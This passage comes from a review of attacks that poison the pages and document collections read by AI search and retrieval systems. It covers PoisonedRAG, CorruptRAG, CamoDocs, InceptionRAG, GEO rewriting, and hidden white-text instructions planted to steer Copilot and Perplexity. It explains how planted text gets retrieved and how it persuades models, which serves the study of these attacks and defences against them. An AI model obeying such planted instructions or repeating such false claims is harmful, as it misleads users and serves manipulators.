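Training offers no protection when the subject is new to the model. Metales and colleagues also made up people and wrote false claims about them. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of these claims. After a single report, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% and Flash 93%, and both accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. To a model, a new product, a small company or a private individual is much like these invented people. Such subjects are often data voids too, which makes a planted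 page easier to retrieve.

### Relevance and credibility

When two retrieved pages disagree, the model needs a basis for choosing between them. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages on contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph arguing for yes and one for no, and recorded which side its answer took. They ran each pair in both orders to cancel out any effect of position. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer took its side.

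The researchers then edited the paragraphs that argued for "yes" and measured the win rates again. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or lowered the win rate, compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" Making the paragraph look more relevant, by adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question and then stated the question, raised the win rate substantially although it added no evidence. In most of the models except GPT-4, paragraphs whose embeddings were closer to the question's also won more often.

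The experiment shows less about credibility than the paper's title suggests. Wan and colleagues deliberately left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings, so the models had to judge an anonymous paragraph by its style. They also told the models to use only the information in the text. A human reader given the same paragraphs would also have lacked the most useful clue, the publisher's name.

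*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether a source's identity affects which of two conflicting facts a model favors. The researchers took fictional entities, such as people and buildings, from the existing NeoQA dataset. They altered the details to produce 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a date of birth. They then attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user, and measured how much the attribution shifted the probability of each answer. Of the 13 models they tested, all with publicly downloadable weights, 11 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Government agencies ranked first and newspapers second. The preference remained when the models could decline to answer, which most did in only a minority of cases.

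Models consider credibility when told who published a text, but they may judge it by the name alone. The newspapers in this experiment were fictional, with names like "The [Town] Herald" and no record of accurate reporting. Anyone can register a website under such a name. All 13 models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, and an attacker can inflate some of those figures.

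A model's stated assessment of a source does not reliably predict how the model will use it. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing single paragraphs were, and found little connection between the ratings and the paragraphs' win rates. In 38 of Schuster and colleagues' 195 comparisons, a model named one kind of source as more credible but favoured the other kind when the two disagreed about a fact. So a chatbot may correctly call an anonymous forum post weak evidence and still base its next answer on one.

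### Position in the context

Older models made better use of a document at the beginning or end of a long context than of one in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this persists, using 500 questions in each language tested. Each model received 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and the researchers moved that document through five positions from first to last. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by only 2.1 percentage points between its best and worst positions, compared with 6.8 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The gap was often wider in other languages, reaching 6.2 points in Arabic for DeepSeek-V4, another very large model. These results are for models that answer directly. Li and colleagues conclude that position makes almost no difference for models that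 first write out a long chain of reasoning.

In that experiment, the other 19 documents were only filler. Search results are more likely to contain a page that supplies a wrong answer. Cuconasu and colleagues placed a hard distractor among harmless passages and tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. The distracting effect was 36–44% when the distractor was at the start or end of the list and 28–34% when it was in the middle. But when they used five passages returned by a real retrieval system, the order made no significant difference. The model answered 68.5% of questions correctly with the passages in ranked order, 71.3% in reverse order, and 71.0% in random order. Their explanation is that useful and misleading passages both tend to rank high, so a favoured position helps both.

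That result averages accuracy over many questions, but an attacker cares about one passage. If ranking first helps the planted page on some questions and the honest page on others, average accuracy can stay flat even when the planted page gains on the question the attacker chose.

Two other studies disagree on whether models favour the top of the list. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) found that models drew most on the first documents when these were in ranked order, but about equally on all positions after the researchers shuffled them. This suggests the models were responding to the better content of the top results. But *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that Llama and Gemma models took more of their political slant from documents at the beginning of the context. Order can matter more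 for political questions because they have no single correct answer for the model to find.

### Rewriting a page or moving it up

Someone promoting a page can try to raise its rank or rewrite it so that the model uses more of it. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) favoured rewriting in *GEO*, the paper that named generative engine optimisation. They took the top five Google results for each query, had a language model rewrite one chosen at random, and let GPT-3.5 answer from all five. They tried nine kinds of rewriting on a test set of 1,000 queries.

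"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" mainly measured the share of an answer's words in sentences that cited a given page, with earlier sentences counting for more. The five pages' scores were scaled to add up to 100%, so an even split would give each page 20%. An unedited page scored 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, and citing sources to 24.6%. Stuffing the page with keywords from the query lowered it to 17.7%. The often-repeated claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%" refers to the increase from 19.3% to 27.2%, which is 41% in relative terms but about eight percentage points.

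Anyone willing to invent a statistic can easily add one to a page. In one of the paper's examples, a rewrite added the phrase "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to an article on automation, and the article's visibility rose by 65.5%. Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of the answer cited the page, but did not test whether the model would detect an invented figure.

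*GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* also tested rewriting all five pages at once, as might happen if every publisher adopted GEO. When every page cited sources, the fifth-ranked page gained 115.1% in visibility and the top-ranked page lost 30.3%. The paper presents this as good news for small publishers, who struggle to reach the top of ordinary search results. An attacker whose page barely makes the top five would benefit in the same way.

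Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, got much less encouraging results. They assembled more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents on products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. They tested most of the original rewriting methods, and two of their own, on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They measured how many places a page moved up in the order in which the answer cited its sources, rather than counting words. They compared this with the effect of putting the unedited page first in the context.

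With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain, and all three came from the two new methods. Adding statistics to a page on a debate question moved it down by 0.80 places. Adding quotations moved a retail product up by an average of 0.06 places, whereas putting its description first in the context moved it up by 2.77. The gain fell to 1.78 places for the second position and 0.67 for the third. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no rewriting method produced a significant gain in any subject, but moving the page to the top produced one in all six.

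Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of measure, since an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it any earlier. They add that the GEO paper's position-adjusted scores confirm their result because those scores are generally lower. This argument is weak because the adjusted score for added quotations, 27.2%, was only slightly below the plain word-count score of 27.8% and far above the 19.3% for an unedited page. The experiments also used different models, and often ten documents instead of five, so the measure may not explain the whole gap.

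Their measure also has a problem, because a model that works through its documents in order will cite the first one first even if it rates them all equally. This matters less for the product questions, where the model had to choose and rank the best five of up to ten items, and those questions showed some of the largest effects of position. They also help explain why order can matter so much here and so little in the tests with factual questions. If only one document contains the answer, the model has a reason to look for it anywhere in the list, but if ten keyboards all fit the request, it has little besides their order to choose by.

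Other research is more favorable to rewriting than Puerto and colleagues' results. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) introduced AutoGEO, which infers rules about the content a particular system tends to use and rewrites pages to follow them. Its developers report that it outperformed earlier GEO methods on three datasets with leading models, even for pages that had little visibility. A method fitted to one system could well succeed where general advice about quotations and statistics fails, but its rules may need updating whenever the provider changes the model.

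According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), most GEO research keeps the set of retrieved documents fixed. The gains it reports therefore concern only a page's influence on the answer once it has been retrieved. On the open web, rewriting a page can also change whether the search engine returns it. Ranking affects both retrieval and influence, because a higher position makes retrieval more likely and may also place the page earlier in the model's context. Someone who can work on either ranking or influence, but not both, will usually gain more from ranking.

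### Copies and independent witnesses

Three pages that make the same claim are better evidence than one if their authors found it out separately. Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 99, which is a 1% chance of being true, and a page making the claim is ten times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply the odds by 10 for every independent page. One page gives odds of 10 to 99, or a belief of 10/109, about 9%. Three independent pages give

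1/99 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000/99

which is a belief of about 91%.

Suppose the second and third pages are copies of the first, made by people who checked nothing. They would have copied a false claim as readily as a true one, so each copy multiplies the odds by 1 and the belief should stay at 9%. A reader that treats each copy as independent evidence would instead reach 91%. Real reprints may fall somewhere in between. If each of the two copiers reprinted every true claim but rejected one false claim in ten, each reprint would multiply the odds by 1/0.9, and the belief would rise only to 11%.

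Copying is common in journalism. Metales and colleagues used a program to search 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-duplicates, and it matched 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the matches they examined came from news agencies, newspapers under common ownership, or licensed content. So several honest websites can repeat one planted story without further effort by the attacker.

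To find out how models treat such copies, the researchers presented each of 80 false claims about invented people as a single report, as three identical reports from different outlets, or as three differently worded reports. In another version, they added a note saying that the three identical reports were reprints of a single wire story. The table shows how many false claims each model accepted.

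| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with note | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, behaved much like the reader who counts copies as witnesses, even when the researchers included the note against doing so. More copies did not always increase their acceptance, which fell to 44% and 50% with ten. How well Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist copies depended partly on how the researchers put the question. Its acceptance rose from 64% to 76%, but the increase was not statistically significant, and it accepted none of the claims once it had the note. When the researchers also allowed the answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report and 59% after three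 copies. These percentages count accepted claims, while the worked example uses degrees of belief, but copies alone should change neither.

Wording also made a difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It accepted all the claims after three differently worded reports, and still accepted 36% when a note identified the reports as rewrites of one story. Search systems don't usually supply such a note, so an attacker who rewords each copy can remove the most obvious sign that the copies share a source. In GroupQA, an experiment that *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites, paraphrased repetition changed models' answers more readily than the same number of diverse documents.

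Repetition can even outweigh the preference for official sources. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models one table from a government agency and two identical, conflicting tables from two social media users, and all 13 switched to the users' version. They did the same when both tables came from a single user. When one table named both users, the models mostly stayed with the government. On average, repeating the table shifted the preference by 30 percentage points or more, while naming a second user in a single table shifted it by about 6. The models evidently responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

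This conflicts with one result from Metales and colleagues, in which Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims after seeing three copies from a single outlet, but 71% after seeing copies from three outlets. Schuster and colleagues included the same small model among the 13 they tested, but they had it choose between two conflicting values, whereas Metales and colleagues had it judge a single claim. Either way, an attacker would do well to spread the copies over several sites. PoisonedRAG, an attack on fixed document collections, also plants several texts for one question. Defences that let retrieved passages vote on the answer depend on how well they recognise copies.

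### Silence from the other pages

Pages that do not mention a claim can also be evidence about it. In one test, Zhang and colleagues added a sentence recommending "Sol Azteca", a nonexistent restaurant, to the snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin, Texas. The research agent had also retrieved other guides to the city's Mexican restaurants, but its report still called Sol Azteca "highly recommended", in the same paragraph as several real restaurants.

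A careful reader might have wondered why no other guide listed the restaurant. Suppose, as in the example above, that the Reddit sentence has raised the reader's belief that the restaurant is outstanding to 9%. Suppose also that any independent guide would list an outstanding restaurant half the time and never list a fictional one. Each guide that omits the restaurant then halves the odds. After four such guides, the odds are 10/16 to 99, a probability of about 0.6%. This calculation works only for pages that could be expected to mention the restaurant, so its absence from an article on Austin's bus routes would not change the odds.

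Metales and colleagues came close to testing this when they mixed three copies of a report with seven reports on other subjects. Acceptance of the false claims hardly changed for phi4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 71% to 40% for Llama 3.2, and rose from 76% to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the seven reports offered no evidence for or against the false claims, so a good reader would have ignored them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase is hard to justify as a response to evidence, and Llama's decrease may be due to the longer text, since its acceptance also fell when it read ten copies.

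The mention rates in Zhang and colleagues' experiments are better evidence, because the promoted items were fictional and the agents had retrieved other pages on the same topic. Between 47% and 70% of the reports whose agents had retrieved a poisoned thread left the item out. Some of those omissions may reflect doubt, but others may be due to lack of space or to the agent missing one sentence in a long thread. A request for recommendations may also lead a model to list every name it finds, so that a restaurant recommended by one source appears beside one recommended by five. To separate these explanations, a researcher could keep the length of the context fixed and vary only whether the pages that don't mention the restaurant are guides that would be expected to list it.

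## Attacks on a fixed document collection

In laboratory tests of retrieval poisoning, researchers add a few of their own documents to a collection and ask the model a question to which they know the correct answer. The attack succeeds if the model gives a wrong answer that they chose in advance. Because the researchers run the whole system, they can see which passages reached the model's context, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial search engine. But their planted text does not face the ranking signals, moderators and spam rules that it would on the web.

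### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) described what they called the first attack of this kind. The attacker picks a target question, such as "Who runs OpenAI?", and a target answer, such as "Tim Cook". The attacker can add texts to the collection but cannot read its existing texts or send questions to the model.

A planted text has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the system ranks it among the top k passages for the target question, where k is the number of passages that go into the context. The generation condition is that the model gives the target answer when it reads the planted text alone. These conditions roughly match exposure and influence, but the generation condition is easier to meet than influence in real use, where the model reads other passages too.

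The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question matches it as closely as possible but contains no answer. A fluent false article may lead the model to the target answer but be worded too differently from the question to rank among the top results. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts. GPT-4 wrote a passage of about 30 words meant to produce the target answer, and a model then tried to answer the question from it. If the model didn't give the target answer, GPT-4 wrote another passage. This took between one and three attempts on average. To secure retrieval, the researchers used the question itself as the other part. In a second version, they assumed access to the retriever's internal parameters and adjusted the wording to raise the similarity score, which made little difference to the results.

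In control experiments, attacks rarely succeeded when one condition failed. When the planted text was only the question, the system retrieved it every time, but the model gave the target answer in only 2–6% of cases. Text optimised to steer the model, but not to be retrieved, never reached the context and succeeded in 1–2% of cases. However, the attack did not always need a separate part for retrieval. Without the question in front of it, the false passage worked every time on one of the three test sets, presumably because it already shared enough of the question's vocabulary. It worked 57% and 69% of the time on the other two.

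The usual measure in this research is the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = target questions answered with the target answer / all target questions

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target answer appeared in the model's response. This method can count responses that mention the false answer without endorsing it, but when the researchers read the responses to judge success, the rates usually differed by no more than a few percentage points.

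The experiments used 100 questions from each of three public test sets. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, with collections of about 2.7 million and 5.2 million texts, and MS MARCO has about 8.8 million texts from web pages. With five planted texts per question, the attack's success rate against Google's PaLM 2 model was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. Across all eight models, success rates ranged from 88% to 99%.

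Those models are now out of date, and the high rates are largely due to the set-up. The system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so on Natural Questions 96% of what the model read was planted, and it had almost no genuine evidence to weigh against the false answer. Success fell when the researchers retrieved more than five passages. It also fell, to between 52% and 72%, against an agent that could search several times before answering. The five-text set-up is still used as a benchmark. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) evaluated their detector on it in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. The detector looks for influential words that recur across retrieved documents, so it has much less to find when an attacker plants only one document.

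### From five documents to one

Writing five texts for every question is a lot of work, and several pages with the same claim are easier to notice than one, but an attacker may not need that many. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages in the clean collection supported the correct answer. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, it succeeded in 52–83% of cases on four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

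The researchers' own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded 84–98% of the time with a single planted text on the same models and test sets. The text repeats the question, describes the accepted answer as outdated, and presents the target answer as current. In a second version, a language model turns this template into a connected passage meant to mislead the system on related questions too. Success stayed about the same when the researchers raised the number of retrieved passages from five to 30, even though only one of them was planted.

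A claim that the answer recently changed is powerful because it explains away the evidence against it. Suppose four honest passages give the old answer, and each would do so 90% of the time if that answer is still right but only 10% of the time if it was never right. Each passage then multiplies the odds against the new answer by nine, and four independent passages multiply them by 9⁴ = 6,561. But if the answer changed last week, older passages would still give the old answer 90% of the time, so a reader who believes in the change has no reason to count those four passages against it. This reasoning is sound when the change is real, and a genuine correction looks much like a false one. The mistake is believing that the answer changed because one unknown source says so.

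Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute their attack's success to models tending to trust recent information, but their experiments do not establish this. The attack worked about as well when they deleted the individual words that marked one answer as outdated or the other as the latest.

In *ToxicRAG* (September 2026), Lu, Li and colleagues used a longer version of the same story. They had a language model write a single document of up to 220 words for each question. The document acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names up to 15 authorities that supposedly agree on the new one. For a question about who played a part in a film, for example, the document might report that newly catalogued studio contracts had exposed an old error in the cast list. If a test model still gave the old answer after reading the document, the researchers had the document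 revised up to twice.

In tests on four small Llama and Qwen models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded in 86–91% of cases on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS MARCO. CorruptRAG's rewritten version, run for comparison, succeeded in 55–77% of cases across the three datasets. Varying the number of named authorities between five and 25 made little difference. The tests did not include a version of the document without named authorities, so it remains unclear whether the authorities contribute anything beyond the story itself.

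These numbers call for more caution than those for the earlier attacks. Lu and colleagues searched only part of each collection. For Natural Questions, they indexed just 115 to 127 genuine passages, all associated with the test questions, and added 100 planted documents, so nearly half the index was poisoned. Each result also comes from a single run of 100 questions. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B gave the target answer 88% of the time in the main experiment but only 71% in a later one with apparently identical settings. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival attack, which was at most 11 points. The researchers do not claim that the lead is statistically significant. Their results support the more modest conclusion that a detailed account of a change can mislead small models, as CorruptRAG's simpler version had already misled larger ones.

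### Text that blends in

The early attacks had an obvious weakness because the planted text contained the user's question. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that removes any retrieved document containing a near copy of the question. The filter cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and a simple prompt injection to below 12% on every combination of three open models and three test sets. It did little harm to accuracy in these collections, but on the web it could also remove legitimate help pages that use customers' questions as headings.

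CamoDocs, published in August 2026, leaves the question out of the poisoned documents. A language model writes ordinary passages about the subject and others that support the false answer. The attacker cuts both into pieces and replaces some words in the ordinary pieces to make their embeddings less alike. A second model discards the replacements that would disrupt the sentence most. The attacker then joins each ordinary piece to one that supports the false answer. The resulting documents get past filters that look for a tight cluster of similar documents.

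Jung and colleagues tested CamoDocs against seven defences, planting ten documents per question and using 1,000 questions from each test set. On HotpotQA, its average success rate across the defences was 61–63% for the three open models, 61.8% for GPT-5.4 mini and 55.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These two commercial models are among the newest tested in this line of research, though both are the smaller, cheaper kind. CamoDocs did much worse on the other test sets, which the researchers tried only with the open models, averaging 32–35% on Natural Questions and 25–26% on MS MARCO. PoisonedRAG averaged 42–46% on both, so leaving out the question evidently made CamoDocs less effective. TrustRAG, the most effective defence against CamoDocs, held its success rate to between 8% and 29% but could also discard most of the honest evidence.

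CamoDocs disguises its documents from software but not from human readers. In a published sample, the names of an app and a programming tool appear mid-sentence in a passage about a musician. Discarding disruptive words made the text more predictable to a language model by a standard measure, but the sample still reads as nonsense. A Reddit moderator who saw it would probably delete it, and the ten documents would have to stay on public pages until somebody asked the question.

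InceptionRAG plants documents that together imply a false answer without stating it. For example, an attacker who wants a model to name the wrong winner of a World Cup can plant one document saying that the chosen country won a different tournament, and a second saying that the same team won both. Neither document gives the false answer on its own, so a filter that examines documents one at a time may let both through. The model then combines them and draws the false conclusion. HotpotQA was designed to test this kind of reasoning, with questions that require a system to combine facts from several passages.

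*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) planted the two documents in the three standard collections and had the system retrieve ten passages, so honest text outnumbered planted text by four to one. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the attack succeeded in 88.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 90.3% on HotpotQA and 83.3% on MS MARCO. Five defences that filter the retrieved passages reduced these rates to between 15% and 79%. Most of the older attacks did considerably worse against most of the filters.

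Splitting the claim accounts for only part of this success. The researchers also attached short suffixes to the documents, which they tuned by trial and error. Some suffixes presented the text as verified, and others told the model to connect the two statements. Without the suffixes, the success rates were 42%, 66% and 40%, and on each test set at least one older attack did better. Since some of the suffixes are instructions to the model, the full attack is partly indirect prompt injection.

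Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable, because the attack needs a model that can connect two facts. In their tests on Natural Questions, Llama 2 7B gave the target answer only 46% of the time. But it is much older than Gemini 2.0 Flash and differs from it in many ways besides reasoning ability. Stronger reasoning might also help a model detect the attack, for example by flagging a page about one tournament that makes a point of naming the winner of another.

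### What a success rate leaves out

Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on how many texts the attacker plants and how many passages the system retrieves. PoisonedRAG has become a common baseline, so readers can see how its results change between set-ups. The table gives the range of success rates across the models and test sets in each paper, with no defence in place.

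| Source of the result | Planted texts per question | Passages retrieved | PoisonedRAG's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 88–99% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 1 | 5 | 52–83% |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 10 | 32–76% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | 5 | 22–46% |

The models also differ, so the number of texts does not explain the whole decline. All but the first of these papers also present a rival attack, so the researchers had little reason to make PoisonedRAG perform as well as possible. Still, a reader who knows only the 97% figure would expect far too much from a single planted page.

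A more serious problem arises when an experiment all but guarantees retrieval. The success rate is the product of exposure and influence, Pr[E] × Pr[M | E], so when Pr[E] is close to 1, the rate measures almost only influence. Suppose an attack succeeds 97% of the time in the laboratory, where the model always receives the planted text. If a web search engine put that text into the context for only 2% of the people who asked the question, and its influence stayed the same, the attack would change the answer for 0.97 × 0.02, or about 1.9%, of them.

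The success rate can also rank attacks in a misleading order. In Lu and colleagues' test of Llama 3 8B on MS MARCO, ToxicRAG succeeded for 62% of questions and the rewritten version of CorruptRAG for 58%. But at least one planted document reached the context for only 66% of questions with ToxicRAG, compared with 83% for CorruptRAG. Dividing success by retrieval gives an influence of about 94% for ToxicRAG and 70% for CorruptRAG. These are rough estimates, because the researchers counted the retrieval of any planted document, including one written for another question. Still, they suggest that ToxicRAG's long story was harder to retrieve but more convincing once retrieved. Which attack would do better on another search system depends on how strongly that system favours close matches to the question.

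InceptionRAG's success also depends on the number of attempts. For each question, the researchers could try up to 25 combinations of suffixes and keep one that worked. A single pair of suffixes used for every question succeeded only 50%, 65% and 22% of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash. While tuning the suffixes, the researchers gave the system both planted documents directly, as if it had already retrieved them. In a separate test, the retriever found both documents for at least 95% of questions, so retrieval was not a weak point of the attack in these collections. It would be on the web, because the planted text might never reach the context it was tuned for.

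### Which assumptions fail on the open web

All these attacks assume that the attacker can write to the collection, which is usually true on the web. Zou and colleagues support this assumption with an estimate, from a study of training data, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. But in the laboratory, documents are ranked by similarity alone. Google also weighs a page's links, quality and popularity, so a new page that opens with the exact question may score well on embeddings and still rank too low for any model to read it. The small share of poisoned documents that researchers report, such as 0.019% of the HotpotQA collection for CamoDocs, is less impressive than it sounds, because an attack's success depends on its share of the few passages retrieved for one question. In a system that ranks by similarity alone, a handful of well-aimed texts can take most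 of those places.

Repeating the question may be more useful for getting a chunk of an already selected page into the context than for getting the page selected. An attacker who comments on a high-ranking thread only has to get the comment into the context, so the laboratory results are more relevant to such a comment than to a new website.

Poisoning can often succeed even when the attacker doesn't know the question's exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions after planting their texts, PoisonedRAG still succeeded in 79–93% of cases. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that their retriever returned both planted documents for 99.9% of reworded questions. Query fan-out is probably a harder obstacle than rewording, but these studies did not test it. However, a seller who wants to appear in answers about the best antivirus program can guess many of the sub-queries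 and does not need to match any particular one.

A fixed collection favours the attacker in some ways and the defender in others. On the web, a moderator may delete a planted text, a search engine may drop it from the index, or a journalist may publish a rebuttal before anyone asks the target question. None of this happens in the experiments. But the test collections contain honest passages for the questions the researchers chose, and most of these questions are years old and have settled answers, some of which the models learned in training. In Jung and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B answered 37% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any retrieved documents. In a data void, where little reliable information is available on a question, an attacker would not need the techniques that CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG use to discredit an accepted answer.

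The questions in these studies also have short factual answers. Zou and colleagues chose them because it is easy to check whether a response contains a particular name or date. A false name has to displace the true one, so each success is a complete failure of the system. Someone who asks for a good restaurant or a pair of headphones gets a list, and a planted product can join it without displacing anything. This is easier for the attacker and usually does less damage. Much of the commercial motive lies in these recommendations, but a success rate measured on questions about chief executives and film casts is little guide to how often such attacks would work. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov came closer to testing this in their experiments with research agents, which used recommendation questions and recorded exposure separately from influence.

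Of the two factors, influence carries over better from the laboratory, because the model has no reliable way to tell whether a passage in its context came from a test collection or a search engine. But no one has tried any of these attacks on a flagship model with live search, and a commercial system may give the model web addresses and instructions about sources that the test prompts lacked.

Conditions inside organisations are the closest to those assumed in laboratory studies. A company that connects a model to its own help articles and support tickets often retrieves passages based only on their similarity to the question, not on links or popularity. An employee, or a customer whose ticket the system stores, may be able to add a document. Most of the questions are predictable, and many have short factual answers, such as the account number for paying a supplier's invoice.

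## Experiments with web search and research agents

In most experiments with web search, the researchers either give the model the planted page's address or insert the planted text into the results themselves, so they don't test whether a search engine would find the page. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech let Google's ranking decide which pages their research agents saw. Their study is therefore the best source of figures for exposure and influence measured in the same runs.

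### Early attacks on commercial AI search

Two studies from 2024 showed that website owners could steer commercial AI search products once the model was reading their pages. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, built 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news outlets. On some pages they hid an instruction in tiny white text, telling the model that one camera was the best and to mention no other. They then asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between the invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without the instruction and 59.4% of the time with it. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time.

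These figures measure only how much a page influences the answer once the model has retrieved it. The invented pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to return them, so the researchers named their own website in the question. In one test with ordinary searches, they added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked near the top for the laboratory's name. The footnote claimed that GitHub was the only reliable source of information about the laboratory. GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the claim, and Copilot and Perplexity often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, although it ranked first. The test was small and used a page the team controlled, but Zhang and colleagues later studied the same method of adding text to a page that already ranks.

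Nestaas and colleagues also tested the attack with four competing products. Each seller gained by adding a hidden instruction, whatever the others did. But when all four added one, Copilot and Perplexity recommended each product less often than when nobody did. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when its context contained several attacks.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, measured the order in which an answer mentions products. They collected manufacturers' pages for eight products in each of 50 categories and tried to promote the product the model usually ranked lowest. An attacking model wrote instructions to put at the start of that product's page, kept the ones that raised the product's rank, and revised them. With GPT-4 Turbo, the product rose by an average of five places. The researchers then put the altered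 pages on a web server and gave the addresses to Perplexity's Sonar Large Online model. The same instructions, repeated 15 times on each page, raised the products by 2.89 places, a little over half the distance to the top. This test didn't measure exposure either, because no search engine had to find the pages.

### Pages that keep coming back

A research agent writes its own search queries, so an attacker can't know them in advance. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this matters less than it seems, because different queries on one topic often lead to the same pages. They tested this with 176 questions on 11 topics, including cancelling Comcast's internet service, antivirus software, brunch in Detroit, cryptocurrency investments and dating apps for divorced men over 50. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the questions by rephrasing a few originals, varying their grammar, formality and urgency. The researchers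 chose topics on which people consult forums and manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

They put the questions to three research agents whose code is public. STORM researches a subject from three perspectives, Co-STORM stages a discussion among several agents, and OmniThink builds a mind map and expands it. All three got their results from Google through a paid service. For each page u, the researchers calculated its recurrence within a topic:

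ρ(u) = questions for which the agent retrieves u / all questions in the topic

For example, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions about whether a Roomba or a Dyson vacuum was better, which gives the video a recurrence of 11/11, or 1. A page retrieved for three of the 11 would have a recurrence of 0.27. An attacker who comments on a page with high recurrence can reach people who phrase the question in many ways. Recurrence does not show how high the page ranks or whether the model will use the comment.

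User-generated content made up 17–23% of the pages that the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. STORM retrieved an average of 28.4 different pages per question, Co-STORM 12.5 and OmniThink 5.9. STORM retrieved 163 user-generated pages for at least two questions in the same topic, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. Every agent retrieved at least one such page in at least ten of the 11 topics. Questions about cancelling Comcast produced the most, with 48 for STORM alone, while those about weight-loss supplements produced one at most.

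Of Co-STORM's 54 recurring pages, 37 also recurred for STORM, so a single comment on one of these pages could reach users of both agents. Some overlap is to be expected, because the two agents use the same search engine and Co-STORM is built on STORM. An agent that searches a different index might return other threads.

### Planting text without touching the web

The researchers didn't want to mislead real users, so they posted nothing online. They built a program, GEOSTORM, that sits between the agent and the search service. When the results include a page on the target list, GEOSTORM adds the planted text to that page's result and passes everything on to the agent. If Google doesn't return the page, the agent sees no planted text.

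For each topic, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write a passage promoting a fictional product or service, then compress it to about 13 words. They added this sentence to the snippet of the user-generated page that had come up most often in earlier runs without planted text. A typical snippet has about 25 words. In one run, the sentence added to a Reddit thread's snippet described "SilverPath" as the top dating app for divorced men over 50. Co-STORM's report then listed SilverPath as the top choice, ahead of Hinge, OkCupid and Match.com, and cited the thread.

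The simulation favours the attacker in several ways. It leaves out moderation and the delay before indexing, and it puts the planted sentence straight into the snippet, although a search engine might never choose a new comment for its snippet. The target pages also came from runs on the same questions later used for the attack, whereas a real attacker would have to guess what people will ask. The exposure rates show how often the agents retrieve a well-chosen page, but a real comment on that page would reach the model less often.

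### Exposure, influence and the headline figure

The table shows the results when the researchers altered the snippets of one page per topic, three pages, or every retrieved page in one section of a site, such as a subreddit (a Reddit community).

| Agent | Pages altered | Exposure | Influence | Reports that mention the planted item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
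| Co-STORM | Three | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
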